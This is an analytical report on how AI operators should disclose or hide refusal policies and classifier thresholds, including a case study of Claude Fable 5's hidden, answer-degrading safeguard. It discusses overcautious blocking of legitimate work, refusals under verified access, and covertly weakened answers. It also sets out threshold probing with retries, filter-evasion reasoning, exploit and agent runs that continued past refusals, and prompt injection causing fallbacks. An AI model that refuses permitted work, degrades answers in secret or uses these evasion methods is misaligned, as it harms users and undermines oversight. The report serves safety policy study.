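### Three separate choices

Arguments about openness often treat three separate decisions as one. An operator decides whether to publish its policy, a written description of what the system refuses, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It also decides whether to publish the exact threshold. If a safety classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.73, full disclosure would mean releasing the classifier as well as the number, because the number is useless without the scores. Finally, the operator decides whether to enforce the policy every time or at random.

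A tax authority might publish the law, keep its method of picking suspicious returns secret, and check some other returns at random. An AI company could similarly publish a policy in words but keep the cut-off private. This would give honest users more guidance than keeping both secret, while telling attackers less than publishing the cut-off would.

### Looking for the key

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret information used to encrypt and decrypt messages. Methods tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a method. An operator who follows this principle should assume that attackers will learn its policy and how its safeguards work, and then identify what would still be secret.

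A refusal threshold makes a poor secret key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. With a threshold, every reply narrows the possibilities. Someone who can write requests with gradually rising scores can halve the remaining range each time, so ten replies locate the threshold to within one part in a thousand. Keeping a key secret also doesn't inconvenience a cipher's honest users, because they have it, whereas a hidden threshold is hidden from honest chatbot users too.

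The classifier itself is more important to keep secret than the threshold. Outsiders can approximate a filter by probing it, but those probes have to pass through the operator's servers, where the operator can count them. Someone with a copy of the classifier could test thousands of requests without the operator seeing them. Keeping it private is therefore useful even if outsiders soon work out where the boundary is.

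*ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence against people who copy a classifier by studying its outputs. It uses a fixed seed, the starting value for a random-number generator, to choose which inputs get a distorted answer. The same input always gets the same treatment, so repeating it reveals nothing new. The seed is closer to a key, because an operator could keep it secret and replace it easily. In a chatbot, though, the choice would have to depend on the meaning of a request. If it depended on the exact words, every rewording would get a new random draw, so repeatability would be perfect but paraphrase consistency would be poor.

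A verified credential is the best match, because honest researchers hold it and impostors can't work it out by probing.

### When people adapt to a known rule

Economists and computer scientists study a similar problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school admitted pupils based on how many books their parents owned, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread.

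Hardt and colleagues model this as a game in which Jury publishes a rule and Contestant then changes their details if passing is worth the change. Suppose the school, as Jury, wants families with at least 100 books, and a place is worth buying up to 40 more. Anticipating this, the school should set the bar at 140. A family with 100 books will buy the other 40, but a family with 99 would need 41 and won't find it worthwhile. The rule sorts families correctly even though everyone knows it, but some qualified families have to buy books they don't need.

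A public rule can work well if it is hard enough to game. Hardt and colleagues write that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. They accept that some classifiers may still need secrecy to perform well.

How much an attacker loses by gaming a chatbot's rule depends on what the rule covers. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam, where a spammer who removes the link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, an attacker who drops the quantity from a question to Published gives up the information they wanted, but one who replaces an alarming word with a synonym loses nothing. An operator can therefore safely publish a rule about what an answer may contain, but a rule about wording will stop working once it is published and may not work for long even if it is kept secret.

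### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a bank prepares for gaming but keeps its rule secret. Applicants then guess the rule from the decisions they see other people get, and adapt to their guess. The price of opacity is the change in the bank's error rate:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the bank's rule, *g* is the applicants' guess at it, and err(*f*, *g*) is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when it uses *f* and they adapt to *g*. A positive price means secrecy makes the bank less accurate.

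Let *E* be the share of applicants whose outcome changes because they are guessing. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the bank would accept all of these people under an open rule and rejects them all under a secret one. Some of those rejections correct a mistake, and the rest create one. The corrections can't outnumber the mistakes the bank makes under an open rule, so the price is at least *E* − 2 err(*f*, *f*). Secrecy is therefore certain to hurt the bank when

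*E* > 2 err(*f*, *f*)

A bank that misjudges 5% of applicants when its rule is public will lose accuracy by hiding the rule if applicants' guessing changes more than 10% of outcomes. Below that level, secrecy can help or hurt accuracy. It helps when most of the people it shuts out are unqualified.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated a bank keeping its lending rule secret, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the bank rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under an open rule. In one case, an applicant would have got a loan on her true details, but the bank had rejected nearly all her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details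 and was rejected.

This result arises partly because the bank raises its threshold on the assumption that qualified applicants will know how to meet it. A chatbot that answers plainly harmless questions as they stand doesn't need its users to adjust anything. But some chatbots expect users to adjust. OpenAI advises users to try again with a narrower scope, which helps only those who can tell what to narrow.

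Hiding a rule can hurt the decision-maker more when the rule keeps changing. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of old ones, as students might respond to past admission cut-offs. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old rules. A γ of 0.9 means about ten times as many mistakes. Real users are unlikely to behave as badly as the worst case, but if a developer retrains a classifier without telling them, they will still be adapting to the old boundary.

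An operator could also disclose part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) found that publishing the scoring formula with only a range for the threshold has the same limited effect as making gaming somewhat harder. Publishing several candidate rules and secretly using one of them had a larger effect. On data designed to show this, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one public rule to 99.2% with three candidates. An intermediate amount of ambiguity usually worked best. However, they assume that people are cautious and change their details only if they are sure to pass under every candidate rule, and someone who can resend a request without penalty has no reason to be so cautious.

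The benefit of secrecy also fades over time. In Geary and Gouk's *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), simulated people shared the decisions they received, with 5% of the reports wrong. On a dataset about credit card fraud, a hidden rule did well at first but lost its advantage within 100 shared decisions, which is as many as the users of a popular chatbot could share in an afternoon.

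### Rules, standards and uncertain limits

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards. "Do not drive above 50 miles per hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides later what was reasonable. Rules aren't necessarily simpler than standards, since a rule can have dozens of exceptions.

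When lawmakers write a rule, they work out the right answer once, so the people who want to comply don't each have to work it out for themselves, as they would under a standard. A rule therefore saves more work when the same situation comes up often, and some chatbot requests come up thousands of times a day.

A secret safety classifier combines drawbacks of rules and standards. The developer fixes its content in advance, as with a rule, but users have to guess at it, as with a standard. They also don't get a court's judgment explaining the decision.

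Uncertainty can make people either more or less careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, identify two opposing effects. An offender may escape punishment, which weakens the incentive to comply. But each step back from the doubtful area also lowers the chance of punishment, which can make people more careful than the law requires. If the fine is a fixed amount *K*, the expected payoff from conduct *x* is

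*B*(*x*) − *K* × *F*(*x*)

where *B* is the benefit and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below *x*. A person who cares only about the average result keeps going as long as the next unit adds more benefit than expected fine.

### A worked example

Suppose an actor gains 1 for each unit of conduct, up to 60 units, and loses 15 if the conduct exceeds a limit. The actor knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 − *w* and 50 + *w*.

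| *w* | Where the limit may be | Payoff from staying safe | Payoff from going to 60 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 48 to 52 | 48 | 45 | 48 |
| 10 | 40 to 60 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

With *w* = 2, each unit beyond 48 adds 1 to the gain but raises the chance of the penalty by 25 percentage points, for an expected loss of 3.75. The actor therefore stops at 48, short of any possible limit. With *w* = 10, each unit beyond 40 raises the chance by only 5 points, for an expected loss of 0.75, so the actor goes all the way to 60. A little uncertainty therefore makes the actor more cautious, but once *w* exceeds 7.5, the expected loss per unit falls below the gain and the actor has no reason to hold back.

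If the penalty is only 1, an actor who goes to 60 keeps at least 59, so the actor always goes to 60, however vague the limit is. For any *w* up to 10, the actor holds back only if the penalty exceeds 10 + *w*. An authority that makes its limit vaguer therefore needs a larger penalty to keep the same deterrent.

### Free retries change the result

The actor in the example keeps the gain and pays the fine, whereas someone whose request a chatbot refuses gets nothing. However, that person can usually try again with almost no effort.

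If users had only one try, a secret limit would be a strong deterrent. Suppose a user asks for *x* units of detail and gets nothing if *x* is over the limit. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, the best single request is 40, because asking for 41 adds one unit but brings a 5% chance of getting nothing.

With free retries, the same person can start in the middle and move up or down after each reply. After five replies, which take a few minutes, they know the limit to within one unit. They end up with about 50 on average, almost the same as if the operator had published the limit. An honest user who makes a single cautious request gets 40, so in this example secrecy leaves them with about 10 units less.

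To change this, the operator has to attach a large enough penalty to each refusal. Asking for 50 and falling back to 40 after a refusal yields 45 on average, minus half the penalty, so asking for 40 from the start is better only if the penalty exceeds 10. Real requests vary in many ways at once, so the search takes longer, but the incentive is the same.

### Randomness as a defence

An operator can also make the decision partly random. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) weighed in theory the errors that randomness causes against the gaming it discourages. Geary and Gouk tested a version in which the decision-maker announces two rules and picks one at random for each decision.

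Suppose a loan is worth £100 to an unqualified applicant, and faking the evidence for either of two rules costs £60. If the lender uses a single known rule, the applicant gains £40 by faking. If the lender picks one of the two rules at random, faking the evidence for one gives the applicant a half chance of the loan, which is worth only £50, and faking it for both costs more than the loan is worth. On three datasets, random pairs of rules were more accurate than the best single rule by up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points. This advantage doesn't fade as people share results, because the decision-maker has already disclosed the odds. Geary and Gouk acknowledge the objection that it is unfair for two identical people to get different decisions.

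The advantage appeared only when gaming was neither very cheap nor very expensive. It also requires the applicant to pay another £60 for each new draw. A chatbot user who can draw again for free will keep trying until the favourable rule comes up.

Randomness makes a single probe less informative. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a prompt that gets a harmful answer once may fail on every later attempt. But repeating the probe soon removes most of the uncertainty. If an operator reverses 10% of decisions at random, one reply shows the true decision 90% of the time, and the majority of five replies shows it 99% of the time. The reversals also make the system answer some requests it should refuse, and someone who tries such a request 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer.

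Some randomized defences failed earlier in image recognition. Attackers fool image classifiers by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the classifier's output. Some defences randomly changed the image or the network to make the gradient unreliable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got round these defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven obscured the gradient, through randomness or other means. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

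Recent work on other systems supports this. *ADS-C* states as a general principle that repeated queries can undo any defence that draws new randomness for each query. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a related problem with testing. One defence it examined changed the success rate of a single try but made no difference after 100 tries.

Randomness works better when the attack is fragile. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents SmoothLLM, a defence against attacks that add a carefully optimized string of characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM randomly changes some of the characters in a prompt. With two of the three kinds of change tested, altering 10% of the characters in the added string cut the attack success rate to below 1%. The defence works by disrupting that string, so it doesn't need to conceal the boundary.

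Attacks written in ordinary language are less fragile. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that act on the prompt against 100 such attacks on six models. Without any defence, 13.3% of the attacks succeeded, all on two of the models. The other four refused every attack, so they had no room to improve, but some defences caused them to fail. The best defence improved results by an average of 2.67%, and 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence did worse than the undefended model.

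An operator could randomize refusals without answering dangerous requests. The system would refuse everything beyond the true boundary and, at random, half of the harmless requests just inside it. An attacker could still find the boundary by repeating requests, because a request just inside it would be refused five times in a row only 3% of the time. Honest users would also have half of their harmless requests near the boundary refused.

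### Random audits

Random checks can still deter people if being caught costs them something. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe a lender who checks some claims at random. In their example, an applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than one who gets away with it. The full price of misreporting is

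0.2 + 2 × (chance of detection)

At a 5% chance of detection, misreporting lowers the applicant's expected payoff by 0.3, so the applicant cheats. At 40%, it lowers the payoff by 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. At 20%, both options lower it by the same amount.

The applicant's choice depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the loss, so there is no deterrent if either is zero. For someone probing a chatbot, the loss is usually zero, because even if the system catches every attempt, the user can retry after a refusal without penalty.

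Operators can increase the penalty for harmful attempts by suspending accounts, charging for refusals or withdrawing access that required proof of identity. If a new account costs $20 and each harmful attempt has a 1% chance of getting the current one closed, the expected penalty is 20 cents an attempt, which would deter few determined attackers. Losing verified access to a specialist biology model would be a much larger penalty, because the user couldn't replace it by signing up again.

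Penalties also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that once checks are frequent enough to deter cheating, further checks only add false accusations. They also find that a firm will prefer rare checks with severe penalties if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, although frequent checks with mild penalties would be better for society. An AI company that closes accounts without a workable appeal is in a similar position.

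Uncertainty about the rules adds to this burden. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that legal uncertainty harms firms when bigger departures from the law are more likely to draw enforcement. Extra checks on accounts with many flagged requests work in much the same way. A biologist whose legitimate work keeps triggering a filter could face those checks without knowing what to change.

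Random audits deter misuse without making the refusal boundary less predictable, which is a clear advantage over random refusals. The operator can answer or refuse every request consistently and randomize only which conversations it reviews afterwards.

### When secrecy buys time

Hiding the threshold delays attackers when probing is slow or expensive. Suppose finding the threshold takes 100 replies and the operator suspends any account after five flagged requests in a day. A lone attacker who stays under the limit needs at least 20 days, while 20 people who share their results need one day. The delay is useful if the operator uses it, for example, to train a better classifier after discovering a new attack or to change the threshold before attackers have mapped it. Frequent changes would keep the threshold hidden for longer, but they would also make what honest users had learned about it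 out of date.

Hiding the threshold mostly burdens honest users when retrying carries no penalty and attackers can share what they learn. Attackers have the time and motive to search for the threshold, while someone with a single question about a medicine has neither and may take the first refusal as final. Similarly, in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, the applicants who had seen the fewest decisions lost the most from a secret rule.

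Hiding the fact that a safeguard acted, as Anthropic did with one safeguard on Claude Fable 5, can delay attackers for longer because they can't easily tell whether each attempt triggered it. Honest users can't easily tell either, so they may trust a weakened answer.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the classifier and its exact threshold, because attackers with access to them can prepare a request in private. The case for hiding the policy is much weaker, because most attackers already know that the system is meant to refuse them, while a chemistry teacher would lose the only guide to what it will answer.

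## Visible and hidden safeguards: the Claude Fable 5 case

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, most of its safeguards notified the user whenever they acted, but one was hidden. After a public outcry, Anthropic decided within two days to make it visible and explained why it had hidden it. This explanation is a developer's own account of the trade-off in a widely used product, whereas the models of secrecy in the previous section come from theory and simulation.

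### What the hidden safeguard did

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. Anthropic's launch post said classifiers would stop Fable 5 from answering requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, and users would be told each time.

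The launch post did not mention the hidden safeguard. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document in which it reports a model's safety tests. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, with no notice, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It named three ways of doing this:

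- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, so the model works from something other than what the user wrote.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters instead of all of them.

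Anthropic gave these as examples and did not specify which it used for which requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, quotes a longer extract in which Anthropic says it expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended loss of effectiveness. A user could therefore receive deliberately weakened code and have no easy way to tell it from code with ordinary mistakes.

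Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be heavy. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of their requests, compared with about 3% if they sent 1%. Anthropic did not publish their share of traffic, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

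Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company treated as possible signs of distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs, but the prototypes show that weakening a model on one subject can disturb its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

### Anthropic's argument for hiding it

Anthropic announced the reversal on the evening of June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests that the safeguard flagged would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers who connect to the model directly would receive a refusal with a reason.

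*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly with "very few false positives". The company now calls this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and says users should be able to see what safeguards exist and why. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a spokesperson's warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

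The signal-detection formulas from the start of this report show how much visibility could help someone evade a filter. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the wordings of a forbidden request. Someone who tries ten wordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it, if the results are independent. If the filter shows a notice whenever it acts, that person also knows which wording worked. To reduce that chance to about 10%, the operator must cut the miss rate to 1%.

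If the filter's separation, *d′*, is 4, the operator can cut the miss rate to 1% by lowering the threshold, but the share of harmless requests it flags then rises from about 0.3% to 4.7%. If the operator instead improves the filter until *d′* is 5, it can reach the same miss rate while flagging only about 0.4% of harmless requests. Building a better filter takes much longer than lowering the threshold, which fits Anthropic's remark that visible safeguards take time to get right.

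Hiding the filter would only make the attacker unsure which answers to trust. The ten attempts would still succeed just as often. That uncertainty is probably less useful as a safeguard in AI development than in many other subjects, because a rival laboratory can run the code it receives and measure how well it works. Anthropic published no evidence of how much hiding the filter would have slowed such a rival.

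### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. After the reversal, Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

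Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's premise that a notice on every block gives attackers an "oracle", the term cryptographers use for the padding errors described earlier. But Mowshowitz argued that hiding the safeguard had spread suspicion far beyond the people it affected. The hidden safeguard was meant to affect 0.03% of queries, but if users worry about sabotage on 3%, the damage is much greater than if a visible safeguard switches models on 0.3%.

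The 3% is hypothetical, but the argument is convincing because Anthropic's comparison of false positives leaves out this harm. Users couldn't confirm that the hidden safeguard hadn't affected their requests, so any poor answer about machine learning could look like sabotage. Mowshowitz saw many people confidently claim that the true rate must be well above 0.03%, though none of them could check. Researchers had a similar problem, because a hidden reduction in quality could make benchmark scores wrong.

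Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output in ways its users can't see, often through training. That makes the hidden safeguard less unusual than some critics implied. But when training produces an ordinary refusal, the user knows the model has declined, whereas this safeguard was designed to produce what looked like a normal attempt.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objecting that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the restriction would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the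 policy strengthened the argument that safety concerns are "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

A notice doesn't answer these objections, because making a boundary visible can settle a complaint about deception and still leave people just as angry about where the boundary lies. The case is also weak evidence about trust among ordinary users, since these reactions come from people who work on AI or write about it, and most came within days of the launch. The reactions do show that secrecy can quickly damage a company's standing with experts, including some who usually support its safety work.

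### How often the visible safeguards acted

Reports of the launch gave conflicting figures for how often the visible fallbacks occurred. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company article, attributes a figure of about 0.05% of queries to Anthropic. Anthropic's launch post gives under 5% of sessions, and the 0.05% figure appears neither there nor in the system card's description of the safeguards.

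The two figures, under 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries, don't necessarily contradict each other, because sessions and queries are different units. If 5% of sessions each had one fallback, sessions would have to average 100 queries for the rate to be 0.05% of queries. That is possible for coding agents but unlikely for ordinary chats. The figures to use are therefore Anthropic's own, which are under 5% of sessions for the visible fallbacks and about 0.03% of traffic for the hidden safeguard.

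Even the 5% figure is little help in predicting what a particular user would experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected counts from outside evaluators. The table adds one from Anthropic's system card.

| What the testers ran | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | About 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
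| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks | 20.9% of trials | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks | The test's evaluators |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | Vals AI |

These tests contain far more science and programming than ordinary use does, so their results are compatible with an average below 5%, but they show how uneven the effect was. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have flagged more than a third of the questions.

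Fallbacks can also remove much of what users gain from the stronger model. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If the fallbacks had affected trials at random, Fable 5 would have scored about 87%. The classifiers may have acted mostly on tasks where the stronger model had the biggest advantage, or switching models partway through may have hurt performance. With only 89 tasks, chance could also explain the lower score.

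Fallbacks were more visible in some interfaces than in others. The chat apps showed a notice when one occurred. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A researcher running hundreds of automated tests could easily miss a switch, even though Anthropic had technically disclosed it.

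Users who saw every notice could still struggle to predict the next one. An article in Understanding AI reports that its author triggered a fallback by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch. By publication, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have changed the classifier, or the decision may have varied by chance.

### Stricter on code, looser on biology

The newly visible safeguard was in use only briefly before Anthropic suspended Fable 5. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter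 cybersecurity classifier.

Anthropic reports that in over 99% of cases the new classifier blocks the technique the researchers found, but that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had tested the technique and concluded that it exposed only routine defensive work, which many weaker models could also do. The requests fell within what the company calls its safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This margin was already much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

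The boundary therefore became stricter for behaviour that Anthropic considered low-risk, after a government intervention that no user could have predicted. It-daily's *False Positives* describes developers' reports of fallbacks during ordinary programming, including a request to find unused lines of code. Terms such as "unsafe" could reportedly trigger a fallback. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in Rust, so a filter that reacts to it would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. These reports are anecdotal, and Anthropic did not publish the false-positive rate before or after the change.

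Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic relayed that assessment to the public. It concerns how well the safeguards stop attacks and does not cover how often they block honest users.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology boundary by rewriting the classifier's rules. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks mentioned earlier comes from the company's own testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that the overblocking had become a running joke. One observer joked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

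The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, mistaken or not, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks concern harmless requests, or whether more dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic reports only that it checked the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. Professional biologists gained less than people asking about their lab results, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause fallbacks.

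Anthropic defends starting with broad safeguards by arguing that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defence of the original strictness, since users could still choose Opus 4.8.

### What the current rules disclose

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what the safeguards are meant to catch. The page also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

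| Subject | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Dual-use biology | Virology, toxicology, drug design, molecular design | Opus 5 may answer |
| Frontier language model development | Distributed training infrastructure, chip design, low-level code for certain non-standard chips | Opus 5 may answer |
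| Extracting the model's reasoning | Attempts to expose its summarised thinking | The system blocks the request, with no fallback |

Users learn from this which subjects are risky, but not the exact threshold. This information is more useful to a virologist, who can expect a fallback, than to a programmer fixing a security bug. Anthropic says that Fable models can help with routine cybersecurity work but that users "should expect high fallback rates".

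The boundary can also differ between platforms that offer the same model. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on August 6, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until then, the same biology question could get a Fable answer on one platform and a fallback on another.

Anthropic's billing rules offer a clue about whether making a safeguard visible increases false positives. For Fable models, Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Model development was therefore among the categories with the lowest rates three months after Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard on it.

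This suggests that making the safeguard visible had only a small or temporary downside in this category. But "lowest" is only a ranking, and the rate could still be higher than the hidden safeguard's would have been. Requests about training infrastructure may also be easier to tell apart from ordinary ones than requests about computer security are. The company's account makes its argument plausible, but outsiders can't test it, because Anthropic hasn't published either safeguard's false-positive rate and the hidden one operated too briefly for them to measure.

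### Blocks on verified users

An outside test of other Anthropic models gives some idea of how often blocks interrupt security work. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two hours to find a vulnerability in an Android app and write an exploit for it. The test covered 13 apps, and each agent tried every set-up twice. Refusals occurred in 25.0% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5. The researchers saw none in the available transcripts of three agents running models from other companies.

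Both Claude models refused even with Anthropic's cyber-verified access, which is intended for legitimate security work. That access doesn't help honest researchers much if the system still blocks a quarter or more of their attempts.

Opus 4.8's refusal rate depended heavily on the kind of task. When the agents had the compiled app but not its source code, Opus 4.8 refused in 34.6% of runs that required a malicious app, but in only 4.3% of those that required a remote attack. Opus 5 refused at similar rates on both, 46.2% and 43.5%. Opus 5 was stricter overall, but its refusal rate depended less on the form of the attack.

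Of the 66 affected runs, 51 ended with a refusal. In 11 of the 66, the agent still produced a working exploit, either because it had saved one before the refusal or because it carried on afterwards. A user could therefore lose hours of work to a late refusal, and the refusal didn't always prevent an exploit.

These figures don't measure how often Fable 5 blocks security work, because Zhang and colleagues tested only Opus models. The refusals aren't necessarily mistakes either, since the cybersecurity safeguards are meant to restrict exploit writing. The figures are useful mainly because outsiders counted the refusals on a fixed set of tasks, and another group could repeat the count after Anthropic's next update.

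### When a fallback makes the user less safe

In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) argues that switching to a weaker model can expose the user to attack. An agent may read a file, email or web page that contains a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider has planted to hijack the agent. If these instructions look like hacking, they may trigger the cybersecurity classifier and move the user to a model that is worse at resisting them.

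The published facts make this plausible. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, and cybersecurity fallbacks still go to Opus 4.8, although fallbacks on other subjects now go to Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.8, unlike Mythos 5, had got worse on this measure. However, hadad gives no measurements of how often a planted instruction causes a fallback and then succeeds against the weaker model.

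Hadad would prefer the system to stop and tell the user why. Users can already choose this by turning off automatic switching, and developers who connect directly get a refusal unless they set up a fallback, so the objection mostly concerns the default in Anthropic's apps. An answer from Opus 5 is usually better than none for someone chatting about biology, but stopping seems the safer default for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can act on a user's accounts, even if it interrupts some harmless work.

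### Waiting for better filters

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, by contrast, it had released Fable 5 with broad filters and planned to narrow them later.

The pause gives Anthropic time to build filters that are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, instead of relying on a stricter threshold. But filters could improve by missing fewer harmful requests while still blocking just as many harmless ones. To show that the new filters handle both kinds better, Anthropic would have to publish the miss rate and the false-positive rate for each subject, before and after the change.

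## Ways to make refusals more predictable

A developer who wants a steadier boundary first has to express steadiness as a number that training can improve.

### Penalizing disagreement

Take a group of requests that all mean the same thing, and count each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0. If *p* is the average over all the wordings and runs, the variance of these scores is

*p*(1 − *p*)

This value is half the chance that two randomly chosen replies from the group will be one refusal and one answer. It peaks at 0.25, when refusals and answers are evenly split, and falls to 0 when the replies are all refusals or all answers.

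The variance has two parts. If *p*ᵢ is the refusal probability of wording *i*, and the tester runs every wording equally often, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ

The average on the right measures poor repeatability, and the variance of the *p*ᵢ measures poor paraphrase consistency. The table shows this calculation for five wordings of a harmless question, using invented probabilities.

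| Wording | *p*ᵢ | *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) | Squared distance of *p*ᵢ from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill the moss on my patio? | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| What kills patio moss? | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Which moss killer works best on a patio? | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| How do I get rid of the moss on my patio? | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| How do I clean moss off my patio? | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

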